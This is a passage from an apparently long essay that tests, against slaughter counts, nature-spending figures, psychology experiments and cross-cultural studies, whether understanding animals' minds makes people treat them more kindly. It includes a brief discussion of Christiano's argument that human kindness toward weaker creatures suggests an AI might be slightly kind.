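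The true number of deaths is higher. Some countries' reports have gaps, and Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that the count leaves out male chicks killed by the egg industry. It also leaves out animals that die of disease or accidents before slaughter.

For fish, the FAO publishes only the weight of the catch, although it counts wild-caught crocodiles and marine mammals one by one. Estimating the number of fish takes a division:

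number of fish = weight of the catch ÷ average weight of a fish.

Fishing crews landed about 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019, according to *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024). More than a quarter were Peruvian anchovies. The estimate is based on a recorded catch averaging 77.3 million tonnes a year and an average fish weight of between 36 and 73 grams. Mood and Brooke collected hundreds of typical weights from research papers, government publications and seafood sellers, and used the average for related fish when a species had no figure. The estimate leaves out illegal catches and fish thrown back dead. Brooke works for Compassion in World Farming, which campaigns on behalf of fish, but six of the paper's seven alternative calculations gave similar results, and the seventh gave a wider range of 1.0 to 2.6 trillion.

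Mood, Lara and colleagues used the same method for fish farms in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (2023) and found that the number of fish killed had grown ninefold since 1990. The latest figure from Fishcount, the group Mood works with, is 130 billion for 2022. Farms kill even more shrimp, around 440 billion a year according to Romero Waldhorn and Autric's *Shrimp production*. Researchers at Rethink Priorities also estimated the wild shrimp catch for 2020.

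| Animals | Killed or caught in a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals (2024) | 87.9 billion | Reported count |
| Farmed fish (2022) | 130 billion | 86–180 billion |
| Wild fish (average, 2000–2019) | 1.6 trillion | 1.1–2.2 trillion |
| Wild shrimp (2020) | 25 trillion | 6.5–66 trillion |

These totals can change without any change in how much people care about animals, because they depend on which species people eat. In 2019, wild fish made up 87.5 percent of the vertebrates killed for food but only 17 percent of their weight. A family that switches from beef to chicken will be responsible for many more deaths, even if it cares about animals as much as before, because one steer yields as much meat as more than a hundred chickens.

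### Does humanity spend a millionth on weaker creatures?

Paul Christiano argues that humans are at least slightly kind, despite the slaughter totals. He uses "kindness" to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He claims that humans collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to this, and argues from this that an AI might be slightly kind as well. He grants that only a small part of what humans spend this way goes to cows.

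We can check his claim against figures for 2023 in the UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026).

1. UNEP says that $571 billion a year, its target for spending on nature in 2030, equals 0.5 percent of world output. World output is therefore about $571 billion ÷ 0.005 = $114 trillion. Since the 0.5 is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about $104 trillion to $127 trillion.
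2. A millionth of $114 trillion is $114 million a year, or about 1.4 cents per person.
3. Governments and businesses spent $220 billion on what UNEP calls nature-based solutions, which include protecting forests, restoring wetlands and farming less destructively. $220 billion ÷ $114 trillion = 0.00193, about 1,900 times Christiano's millionth.
4. About $82 billion of this was governments' domestic spending on biodiversity and landscapes. $82 billion ÷ $114 trillion = 0.00072, about 720 times a millionth.

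A strict count would include only money that people spend for the animals' own sake, such as spending by animal charities. A reliable world total for these charities is hard to find, but it is more than a millionth of world output, or $114 million, because one American charity, the ASPCA, spends more than that by itself. If all the world's animal charities spend between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, which is a guess, the total would be between 8 and 96 millionths of world output.

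Much of that money helps cats and dogs, which people already love. Christiano is interested in concern for whatever weak creatures happen to exist, so an even stricter count would exclude pets. If pets receive nine-tenths of the money (another guess), between $100 million and $1 billion remains for all other animals.

| What counts as kindness | Yearly spending | Multiple of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
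| All nature-based solutions | $220 billion | 1,700–2,100 |
| Governments' domestic biodiversity spending | $82 billion | 650–790 |
| Animal charities (assumed) | $1–10 billion | 8–96 |
| Animal charities without pets (assumed) | $0.1–1 billion | 0.8–10 |

Christiano's claim easily holds on the first three counts. On the last, it might barely hold or even fail, and the result could hardly be called "much more" than a millionth.

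But charity accounts leave out much of what people give up for animals. A logging company that has to leave a forest standing for spotted owls loses money that never appears as spending on owls. Laws on farming impose similar costs. By the rough estimate given earlier, the cage-free egg rules in the leaked EU draft would cost up to about 235 million euros a year, or about two millionths of world output. Adding all such costs would probably lift even the strictest count well above a millionth.

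### Who the money is for

The $220 billion is a poor measure of kindness because much of it serves people. UNEP's definition requires a nature-based solution to benefit human well-being as well as biodiversity. The total includes about $66 billion for sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and $15 billion for managing wastewater. In the notation used earlier, R, what people get in return, could explain all of this spending even if w were zero.

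The $82 billion is a closer measure, but governments also protect landscapes for tourists, clean water and voters who like the view. No one can say what share of a national park's budget is spent for the animals' sake. Still, if that were true of just one dollar in 720 of the $82 billion, it would be enough to reach a millionth.

Soares has a more basic doubt. He thinks people who try to help weaker creatures usually steer them toward what people would like them to be, rather than giving them what they want. He suspects that humans who met a young alien civilization would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than grant its wishes. Similarly, most animal charities neuter cats, for good reasons but not because the cats want it. So even the strict count may include some money that isn't kindness in Christiano's sense.

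### Harm on a much larger scale

UNEP estimates that spending that damages nature totaled $7.3 trillion in 2023, more than 30 times the $220 billion spent to protect it. Governments provided $2.4 trillion of the harmful spending as subsidies, nearly half of it for fossil fuels and about $60 billion for fishing. These subsidies equaled about 2.1 percent of world output, or 21,000 millionths. Governments spent about $29 on them for every dollar they spent on biodiversity at home.

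The other $4.9 trillion is harder to interpret because it consists of loans, bonds and shares in industries that put pressure on nature, such as energy and utilities. A loan to a power company also pays for things that don't hurt animals. The subsidies are the better comparison because governments chose to pay them.

Governments pay these subsidies to make fuel, food and water cheap. The harm to animals is a side effect, as it is for the ants behind Hawking's dam. An agent whose w is positive but small can therefore still do other creatures enormous harm. Most people may care a little about chickens, but the slaughter of 88 billion land animals a year shows that they don't care enough to give up eating them.

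### When a tiny share is enough

Christiano can accept all of this, because he is not claiming that humans make big sacrifices for animals. He means only enough kindness for a trivial effort. When an animal's needs are very cheap to meet, he has a good case for measuring the share of resources set aside for them instead of the harm done elsewhere. If an agent has total resources T and sets aside a share s for weaker creatures, it can afford to accommodate them when

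sT ≥ C,

where C is the cost. The harm the agent does elsewhere doesn't enter into it, unless the same creatures suffer it.

A millionth of humanity's annual output would pay for between 28,000 and 57,000 beaver levelers every year at the American price, which might prevent much of the killing of beavers over flooded roads. Divided among the land animals killed for food, the same money comes to about an eighth of a cent each, which would do almost nothing for them. So people's killing of chickens, which are expensive to spare, is weak evidence about how they would treat a creature that costs almost nothing to leave alone.

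But people don't always pay for help they can afford. The EU still hasn't carried out a reform for caged hens that would cost about two millionths of world output. People also divide their spending on animals largely by affection, so a generous total can leave most threatened frogs with nothing. The total therefore doesn't show what share a creature that depends on others' kindness will receive.

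### Why totals cannot identify a cause

Since 1850, people have learned a lot about what animals want, while the mass of wild mammals has fallen by 70 percent and livestock has grown fivefold. The number of people, their incomes and the power of their machines also grew, and any of these could explain the change, so the totals don't show that understanding animals leads people to exploit them. Whalers also caused much of the loss at sea when people still knew fairly little about what whales want.

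The spending figures also don't show that people protect animals more when they understand them better. Governments' spending on biodiversity and landscapes rose by 11 percent from 2022 to 2023, but no discovery about animals that year would explain the increase. Budgets depend on elections, treaties and economic growth.

Totals can also miss real effects of understanding. When European farmers gave caged hens the nests that researchers had shown hens want, the number of hens killed did not have to change. Totals also combine the effects of people who know a great deal about animals with those of people who know almost nothing. To find out whether understanding makes a difference, researchers have to compare people who have learned something about an animal with similar people who have not.

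## Experiments on people who learn about animals' minds

Psychologists can make this comparison by randomly assigning what people learn. If one large group reads that pigs are clever and another reads that they aren't, the two groups should have had similar attitudes to pigs and bacon beforehand, so a later difference in how they regard pigs probably comes from what they read. Most of these experiments concern meat, partly because researchers can check what people say about it against what they buy.

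### The meat paradox

Most people dislike the idea of hurting animals, but most also eat them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. People can ease this conflict by believing that the animals they eat don't have much of a mind. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people either dried beef or nuts and then asked them about a cow. Those who ate beef gave the cow a lower moral status and felt less obligation to care about animals in general, although nobody had taught them anything about cows.

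Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, made people expect to eat meat. In their main experiment, 120 students at an Australian university went through these steps:

1. Each student rated the mental capacities of a cow or a sheep, such as pain, fear and planning, on a scale from 1 to 7.
2. After an unrelated task, each wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket.
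3. Some expected to sample the meat afterwards and others expected an apple. The food sat in front of them as they wrote, the meat seasoned with rosemary and garlic.
4. Before anyone ate, each student rated the animal they had just written about.

The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among students expecting meat but barely changed (4.40 to 4.38) among those expecting an apple. Students whose ratings fell further also reported feeling slightly less bad, as expected if playing down the animal's mind made the meal more comfortable. Someone indifferent to cows would not have this discomfort to relieve.

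In a simpler experiment, 66 students rated a cow and a sheep after reading that one would graze and the other would be slaughtered. They rated the animal going to slaughter lower, at 4.08 against 4.30. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated this with 959 American meat-eaters in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* and got 4.66 against 4.81. Psychologists compare such results using d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. A d of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. The d was 0.40 in the original experiment and 0.30 in the replication.

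In both versions, the grazing animal always came first, so people might have given lower ratings just because it was the second round. The apple group in the other experiment makes this less likely, since its ratings didn't drop on the second round, but Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat that experiment.

The effect is real but small. People who had just read that a lamb would be butchered still rated its mind above the midpoint of the scale. Guilt may not fully explain the effect. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) had people read about an animal in a distant country. Describing the animal as food was enough to make them think it less able to suffer, even though they had never eaten one.

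### Pigs, tapirs and trablans

Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, tested what happens when people learn that an animal is clever. They began with an invented animal, in which nobody could have a stake, and asked 59 Americans to imagine explorers on another planet who discover creatures called trablans and consider eating them. Some read that trablans use tools and solve problems, and 94 percent of this group voted against hunting them. Others read that trablans fail at even simple tasks, and only 61 percent of this group voted against it. The difference was large (d = 0.84) on a set of questions about whether eating trablans would be wrong.

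The second experiment used 143 people in Britain who ate pork. Each read, in almost identical words, that pigs, tapirs or trablans were either smarter or duller than dogs. They also read that people farm the animal for meat in the West (pigs), in Asia and South America (tapirs) or on the distant planet (trablans). They then rated how bad and guilty they would feel about eating the animal and about its treatment, and how wrong it was to eat it. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

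| Animal | Described as clever | Described as dull | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trablans | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Tapirs | 78 | 62 | 16 |
| Pigs | 53 | 44 | 9 |

Piazza and Loughnan concluded that intelligence didn't matter for pigs because the differences for trablans and tapirs were statistically significant and the difference for pigs was not. But that isn't enough to show that the information counted less for pigs. They also had to show that the three differences differed from one another, and that test gave p = 0.32. If the information counted equally for all three animals, chance alone would produce differences at least this uneven about a third of the time.

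Prior beliefs may also explain part of the pattern. British readers had probably heard that pigs are clever, and the descriptions changed their ratings of pigs' intelligence by 2.7 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3.4 points for tapirs and trablans.

The third experiment is better evidence because it used only pigs. Of 117 people in Britain, some gave their own reactions to the information, while others predicted the reactions of John, a dog owner whose favorite food is bacon. Reading that pigs are smart instead of dull raised people's own scores by about 9 points, from 33 to 43. Those predicting John's reactions expected it to raise his score by 30, from 29 to 60. This time the two effects differed significantly, and they differed again in a second set of data from 168 people.

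Piazza and Loughnan think people know that intelligence matters morally but disregard it when it bears on the meat they eat themselves. Or people may be bad at predicting how John would feel. He is imaginary, and nobody measured the feelings of a real person in his position. People may overestimate how much a few paragraphs would move anyone, including themselves.

Pork-eaters probably care somewhat more about pigs when they learn that pigs are clever. Both British experiments found an effect of about 9 points on people's own views of pigs. Neither result was significant alone, but a rough pooled estimate, which gives more weight to the more precise result, is also 9 points, with a 95 percent range from just above 0 to about 18.

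Stakes could also affect what people learn in the first place. In an unpublished survey of 120 people that Piazza and Loughnan describe, those most committed to eating meat were less interested in reading about the intelligence of pigs (a correlation of −0.28). Their commitment was unrelated to their interest in the intelligence of dogs. People may also forget some of what they do learn. *Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?* describes experiments in which people read about animals' minds and took a memory test a week later. Both meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters showed signs of remembering the animals as having less of a mind than the text had described.

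Vegetarians also have an interest in the use of animals, because many of them consume milk and eggs. Ioannidou's survey in *Minding some animals but not others* found that vegetarians and pescatarians matched their moral concern to what they consumed. They even judged dairy cows differently from beef cows.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) examined whether studying the arguments against eating meat changed the attitudes and meals of philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside. Before the study, Peter Singer, who has argued for vegetarianism since the 1970s, and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after studying the arguments, while Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

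About half of the 1,143 students read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms, and a third said they had watched all of it. The other students did much the same with an article on giving to charity. In a questionnaire about a week later, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group.

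The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have cut back a little, and the change lasted at least several weeks.

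Singer and Cokelet were right about the receipts, but a second measure supported Schwitzgebel. Every student got a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant that had recently added attractive vegan dishes. Only a third used it, and 10 percent of those chose a meatless meal, whichever topic they had studied. Students' opinions also predicted their purchases poorly. The correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was −0.13, so this opinion accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in purchases.

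All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions in the earlier trial were vegetarians, so students might have been copying someone they liked. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the trial with both vegetarian and meat-eating assistants, and meat purchases fell by similar amounts under both. The share of larger purchases containing meat dropped from 51 to 42 percent among 113 students who took the class, and changed little among 226 who didn't.

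This second trial also tested the argument with and without the film, which half of the discussion groups watched first. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose by about as much in both halves, to 51 percent with the film and 56 percent without. But meat's share of larger purchases fell by 15 percentage points among students who saw the film and by only 3 among those who didn't, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The difference is uncertain because each half had receipts from fewer than 60 students. If it holds up, the argument alone was enough to change students' opinions, but they also had to see animals suffering before they changed what they bought. That would fit the distinction between knowing what another creature feels and being moved by it.

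Neither trial followed students for long, and the pandemic ended a plan to track the second group for a year or more. Andrew Jalil and colleagues ran a longer trial with 215 economics students at Occidental College, also in California. A talk on meat's effects on health and the climate lowered the share of meals with meat from 58 to 54 percent. The 2020 paper reported that the effect had mostly faded by the end of the school year, but a 2023 analysis followed students for three years and found that they ate about 9 percent less meat throughout. The talk wasn't about animals, so the trial shows how long a lecture can affect behavior, but not how understanding animals affects it.

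### Professors who condemn meat

In a survey of American professors that Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published in 2014, about 60 percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, not detectably fewer than the 45 percent of the other professors.

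Schwitzgebel has suggested that ethicists behave like the people around them, whatever they conclude in their work. Another philosopher, Eddy Nahmias, proposed that studying philosophy had already changed ethicists when they were undergraduates, which would reconcile the survey with the class trials. The result may also be specific to American professors. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019 and also found that ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues on most questions. The exception was meat, which ethicists condemned more and reported eating less of.

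People who already worried about animals may have been more likely to become ethicists, so these surveys can't show that studying ethics changed anyone. They do show that people can hold a firm, well-informed opinion about meat and still eat much like those who disagree.

### Pooling the trials

Many other researchers have tried to get people to eat less meat. In *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur pooled the most rigorous studies, accepting only randomized trials of a reasonable size that measured what people ate at least a day after the treatment began. The 41 studies they included tested 112 interventions, most of which tried to persuade people with facts and arguments about animals, health or the environment.

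The pooled effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent range from 0.02 to 0.12. If meat-eating follows a bell curve, the average person in a treated group would eat less meat than about 53 percent of the untreated group, where 50 percent would mean no effect. About 85 percent of the interventions had no statistically significant effect in the original papers' tests. Trials that aimed to reduce only red and processed meat had a larger effect, 0.25 standard deviations, but people who replace beef with chicken may increase the number of animals killed.

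Less rigorous studies find larger effects. When Green and colleagues pooled 22 studies that narrowly missed their standards, the effect was 0.20. In 2021, Maya Mathur, one of the three, had led an analysis of 100 studies of appeals to animal welfare, many of which relied on what people said they ate or intended to eat. It found that the appeals made people 22 percent more likely to report eating, or planning to eat, relatively little meat. Some of the gap between the two analyses probably comes from people telling researchers what they want to hear.

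Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praised the newer analysis for its open data and code but objected that many of its effect sizes were guesses, that it handled missing data badly and left out small studies unnecessarily, and that it did not seriously assess the risk of bias. These faults make its estimate of 0.07 less precise than it looks. They don't support the large effects that earlier reviews reported, because those reviews relied on weaker measurements.

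People's purchases may also understate the reforms they would accept. Seth Ariel Green, another of the three, points out that people will support a ban on farming practices while happily eating the products. A shopper who votes to require cage-free eggs gives up very little, and the rule binds everyone else too, whereas one who stops eating eggs on their own has to keep going without them.

### What made people tolerate bears

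Wildlife experiments involve a different kind of stake, because a person who tolerates bears accepts some risk. A 2013 experiment by Kristina Slagle and colleagues compared messages about black bears. Advice on avoiding trouble with bears didn't make readers more tolerant unless the message also described the benefits bears provide.

In the notation used earlier, the message about benefits raised R, what people gain from having bears around, and the advice lowered C, what they lose by living with them. Neither message needed to explain what bears want. The experiment therefore shows that information can increase tolerance, but it gives little evidence that understanding an animal's goals does. It also measured what people said about bears, not how they treated them.

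Appeals to affection have had mixed results. Wang and Basso's *Animals are friends not food* found that presenting farm animals as friends made people feel guiltier and less inclined to buy pork, but did not reduce their intention to buy beef.

### Opinions, purchases and small samples

The class trials allow a direct comparison between what learning did to opinions and what it did to purchases, because the same courses produced both sets of figures. The first trial lowered the odds that a larger purchase contained meat to 0.78 times what they had been. A standard formula turns an odds ratio (OR) into a value of d:

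d ≈ |ln(OR)| × √3 ÷ π.

This gives about 0.14 for purchases, compared with an effect of 0.35 on opinion. In the second trial, the figures were about 0.20 and 0.43. By this rough measure, the classes changed what students said about meat at least twice as much as what they bought. The true gap may be wider, since the researchers couldn't see whether students made up for it by eating more meat off campus.

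The evidence that a personal stake weakens the effect of learning is less secure. It rests mainly on Piazza and Loughnan's experiments, in which some groups had fewer than 30 people. Small experiments in this field can mislead. *The 'me' in meat* reports two experiments, each with about 245 people, in which encouraging participants to feel good about themselves made eating animals seem more wrong. A third experiment, with 719 people and a plan registered in advance, found no such effect. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of pigs, tapirs and trablans with that many people.

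The experiments are also limited by what they taught participants, who learned that pigs solve problems or that factory farms are cruel, but rarely what a pig would choose if it could. Someone might think pigs matter more because they are clever and still not know that they want straw to root in. A more relevant experiment would show people how hard a hen pushes to reach a nest, then measure how much they would pay for her to have one.

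Many of the participants were also students. They are a poor sample of meat-eaters in general, since many don't yet cook for a family or have settled habits, and Californian students may be unusually willing to try vegetarian food. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn that the same class could have no effect elsewhere, or even backfire. Something similar may have happened in their own control group, where students who studied the duty to give to charity were less willing to forgo luxuries afterward than students who had studied meat.

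## Differences between societies, age groups and generations

People raised as hunters and people raised in a religion that forbids killing insects differ far more in how they treat animals than two groups of students who read different articles in an experiment. Nobody assigns people to societies at random, so comparing societies can't isolate a single cause. But if people with similar beliefs about animals treat them very differently, those beliefs can't explain the difference.

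Adults in very different societies hold similar beliefs about whether animals think and feel. *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (Neldner, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 1,025 children and 190 adults in 33 communities, from German towns to forager settlements in Congo and Namibia. Nearly all the adults said that animals have both thoughts and feelings. The researchers estimate that in every community at least 83 percent of adults would say that animals think, and at least 94 percent that they feel. The interviewers asked about animals in general and spoke to an average of about six adults per community, so the study could have missed local differences in beliefs about particular species.

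### Siberian hunters who imitate elk

The Yukaghirs are a small Indigenous people of northeastern Siberia. Willerslev (2004), in *Not Animal, Not Not-Animal*, describes an old Yukaghir hunter named Spiridon stalking an elk (a moose in American English) and her calf. He wore an elk-hide coat and had covered his skis with skin from elks' legs so they sounded like an elk moving through snow. He rocked from side to side as he walked. The elk came toward him with her calf, and he shot them both. He said later that he had seen a beautiful young woman inviting him home, and that he would have died if he had gone with her.

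Yukaghir hunters see elk, reindeer and bears as persons with values much like their own. *The Category of Person* (2015), an excerpt from Willerslev's book *Soul Hunters*, describes their myths, in which the elk is tidy and eager to help its kin. Willerslev thinks this partly reflects what hunters have seen elk do. So these hunters think of elk as moral beings and also predict them very well, and they use that knowledge to get within range.

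In e-flux's *Laughing at the Spirits in North Siberia*, Willerslev describes the rules hunters follow after killing a bear. They bow to it, call it "Grandfather" and blame a Russian for its death. They blindfold it or put out its eyes while croaking like a raven, so that it will think a bird blinded it. They lay its bones on a raised platform, as Yukaghirs once did for honored relatives. Hunters who break the rules are said to lose their luck or suffer worse. Not all hunters are solemn about the ritual. Willerslev once heard a young hunter tell the bear who had killed it, and the older man with the knife burst out laughing, then told him to build the platform.

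Other rules concern how much to kill. Hunters are expected to share meat and not waste it, and a man with a long run of luck may stop hunting for a while, in case the spirit that sends the animals wants his soul in return. A hunter can follow these rules without any concern for the elk. If he expects a spirit to take revenge, he has a selfish reason to hold back, as he would with an animal that could hurt him.

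Anthropologists disagree about whether such rules limited killing. Willerslev found that the Yukaghirs swung between restraint and killing as many animals as they could, since refusing an animal that a spirit had offered might insult the spirit. Robert Brightman argued that the Rock Cree of Canada once killed without limit because they believed that animals treated with proper ritual would be reborn. On this view, the rules could encourage overhunting. Michael Alvard tested for restraint among the Piro of the Peruvian Amazon. Hunters conserving game would have passed up slow-breeding animals such as tapirs and large monkeys, but the Piro shot them whenever the meat was worth the effort.

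Fikret Berkes gives the best evidence on the other side. In the 1910s, Cree hunters in Quebec killed great numbers of caribou with their new repeating rifles, and the herds then vanished from the area for decades. When the caribou came back in the 1980s, some hunters again killed wastefully. Elders told them what had happened the last time, and the next winter's hunt was orderly. The rules seem to have worked there, but the elders' story was about people running out of caribou.

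### Jain shelters, with rooms for insects

Jainism, an Indian religion with about five million followers, forbids violence toward any living thing. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that 92 percent of India's Jains were vegetarian. Two-thirds also avoided root vegetables, because digging them up kills the plant and small creatures in the soil.

For centuries Jain merchants have paid for animal shelters called panjrapoles, most of them in western India. The shelters feed and house old cattle, injured birds and other unwanted animals, usually until they die. The geographer Deryck Lodrick, who studied them in the 1970s, described shelters with a room for insects. Jains brought in floor sweepings and infested grain so that nobody would crush the insects in them, and the staff put out more grain for the insects to eat. Early European travelers claimed that the shelter at Surat hired beggars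 to spend the night there and let its fleas and bedbugs feed on them, though some of these travelers may only have been repeating a story they had heard.

Feeding insects at one's own expense is grade 3, and neither affection nor detailed knowledge of what insects want can explain it. Jain scripture teaches that every creature wants to live and avoid pain, so a Jain could reply that understanding is what moves them, but this is a general doctrine that people could reach without studying insects. Believers also expect to benefit from sparing insects, because they hold that killing weighs down the killer's own soul.

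Doctrine can also lead people to overlook what an animal wants. Shelters generally won't kill an animal that is dying in pain. Gandhi thought the shelters carried out a merciful impulse clumsily. In 1928 he had a doctor give a lethal injection to a suffering calf at his ashram, and he received many angry letters from people who thought nonviolence forbade it. Arvind Sharma and colleagues inspected 54 Indian cow shelters, not all of them Jain, and reported in 2019 that many had poor floors, too little space and little access to pasture. Animal advocates add that the shelters take in worn-out cows and male calves from a dairy industry whose milk most Jains drink.

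Yukaghir hunters know far more about elk than Jain merchants knew about weevils, yet the hunters kill elk and the merchants fed weevils. Doctrine is one reason for the difference. Another is that few crops grow where the Yukaghirs live, so giving up hunting would leave them with little to eat, whereas a merchant could easily afford some grain.

### Children and adults

Comparing age groups in the same country removes many of these differences. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and two colleagues (2021) asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 American adults to imagine that they could save only one of two sinking boats. The boats carried different numbers of people and dogs, or people and pigs.

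| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One human over one dog | 35% | 85% |
| One dog over one human | 28% | 8% |
| One human over one pig | 57% | 93% |
| One pig over one human | 18% | 3% |

The rest couldn't decide. When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 71 percent of the children saved the dogs, while 61 percent of the adults saved the human. (The paper's abstract has "almost all" adults saving the human, which is a stronger claim.) In a smaller second study, participants were asked what a man who always does the right thing would choose, and the results were similar.

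Children rated the intelligence of humans, dogs and pigs, and their ability to suffer, much as adults did, so different beliefs about animals' minds can't explain the gap. Familiarity with dogs may explain some of the variation among the children. In the larger study, children who regularly spent time with dogs leaned slightly toward saving dogs, and the others leaned slightly toward saving humans.

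Paruzel-Czachura and four colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Poland, using a runaway-trolley dilemma with Lego figures. When the choice was between one human and one dog, 58 percent of 170 children saved the human, compared with 83 percent of 178 adults. With a chimpanzee in place of the dog, the figures were 72 and 89 percent. In this study, the adults favored humans more even though they saw a smaller gap between humans and animals in the capacity to feel. On a four-point scale of that capacity, adults rated dogs 0.24 points below humans and chimpanzees 0.22 below, while children rated them 0.36 and 0.65 below.

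Adults may favor humans over animals more than children do because they care more about the planning and reasoning that only humans can do. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Becoming Speciesist* with a story about magical snow that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others less so, though all of them could feel equally. When the person and the monkey were equally clever, American and Spanish adults still favored the person more than children did. The Spanish study also set one person against five monkeys, and on those questions adults and children did not differ detectably. Caviola and colleagues could not explain why. They suggest another possible explanation for the age difference, that children might be more evenhanded between any two options.

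All of these choices were imaginary and required no sacrifice from the children. The children came from Western countries, and those in the American and Polish studies came mostly from cities. Their concern for animals may also rest on little understanding. In research described in Faunalytics' *Children Love Animals*, younger children judged animals mostly by their looks and did not consider sentience.

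Attitudes toward meat seem to change in adolescence. Faunalytics' *More Evidence That Children Think Differently Than Adults About Animals* reports that 13 percent of children thought eating meat was okay, 36 percent thought it wasn't, and the rest were ambivalent. Among adolescents, 36 percent thought it was okay and 19 percent thought it wasn't. The psychologist Luke McGuire told the University of Exeter that learning how the food system works probably causes the change, as young people look for ways to ease their discomfort about harming animals, much like adult meat-eaters who play down animals' minds. *Values Over Virtues* (2025) similarly argues that children learn to eat some animals while caring about others by seeing how much food matters in their culture. If so, young people come to regard animals differently because they learn what humans do with them, not because they learn what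 animals want.

### Americans and their wildlife since 2004

American attitudes toward wild animals have become more favorable. *Social value shift in favour of biodiversity conservation in the United States* (Manfredo, Teel and colleagues, 2020) compared surveys of 12,673 people in 2004 and 20,674 people in 2017 and 2018, all in the same 19 western states. People rated their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale. Some statements, such as "Fish and wildlife are on earth primarily for people to use," expressed what the researchers call domination. Others, such as "I view all living things as part of one big family," expressed mutualism, the view that wild animals belong to one's own community.

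The researchers sorted people into four types. "Mutualists" scored high only on mutualism, "traditionalists" scored high only on domination, a third type scored high on both, and a fourth on neither. With every state counted equally, the share of mutualists rose from 26.6 to 31.5 percent, and the share of traditionalists fell from 40.1 to 32.8 percent. The share of mutualists rose more in California, from 38 to 48 percent, but hardly changed in Colorado and Hawaii. In Wyoming and North Dakota, the share of traditionalists rose slightly, though possibly by chance.

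| Born | Mutualists in 2004 | Mutualists in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1945 | 20.7% | 27.5% |
| 1946–1964 | 25.5% | 31.7% |
| 1965–1980 | 30.3% | 37.0% |
| 1981–1996 | 34.7% | 41.5% |

Younger generations were more mutualist in both years, but each generation also became more mutualist, by six or seven points. The trend is therefore not only due to younger people replacing older ones. The rise within generations also means that adults don't inevitably lose concern for animals as they age, although each survey questioned different people.

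Urban living predicts these values well. In 2018, after adjusting for economic output, states with an urban population share 10 percentage points higher had a share of mutualists about 5.7 percentage points higher. Output had no detectable effect. The researchers urge caution because the analysis has only 19 data points and a state's output is a crude measure of how well off its people are. *The changing sociocultural context of wildlife conservation* (2020) does link the shift to wealth, as well as to education and urban life. It also reports less support for killing wolves in more mutualist states.

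### Learning about animals or living apart from them

*Wildlife Value Shift Due To An Unexpected Path* proposes that as Americans became richer and more urban, they first stopped facing danger from wild animals and stopped living off them. Then, with little direct contact, they began to see animals as more like humans, helped by films and pets. The researchers doubt that evidence about wildlife persuaded anyone. The trend could still be an example of the expanding circle, with people caring more about animals as they learn more about them. The surveys can't rule this out because they didn't test what people knew, and Americans may have learned from nature films between 2004 and 2018. The same article warns that people who see wild animals as more like humans may go too close to them in national parks, which suggests that concern can grow along with misunderstanding.

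The interviews in 15 countries fit neither explanation well. Neldner and colleagues found that rural adults were more likely than urban adults to think animals' minds are like ours. About 80 percent of urban adults said animals think differently from humans, compared with 57 percent of rural adults. If believing that animals have humanlike minds were enough to make people protective, rural people should be more protective than urban people, but in the American surveys they aren't. The United States was not among the 15 countries, however, so Americans might differ.

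Wealth alone doesn't explain much either. Manfredo, Teel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18,477 people in 33 countries for *Enduring cultural legacies affect Euro-American wildlife values*. They found that mutualism prevailed in Latin America, while domination was more common in the richer United States and Canada. They link the difference to religion, colonial history and Indigenous ideas about animals that Spanish and Portuguese colonizers found compatible with their own.

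How much people have to fear or lose from wild animals seems to matter more. *International disparities in conservation priorities are more complicated than Global North–Global South divisions* reports a survey of ten groups in Britain, the United States and sub-Saharan Africa. Rural Britons, who have no lions, elephants or wolves in their countryside, were the most willing to put wild animals' interests before people's, ahead even of urban Britons. Tanzanians were the least willing. One exception to the pattern is that people in Mau, Kenya, favored wild animals more than rural Americans did.

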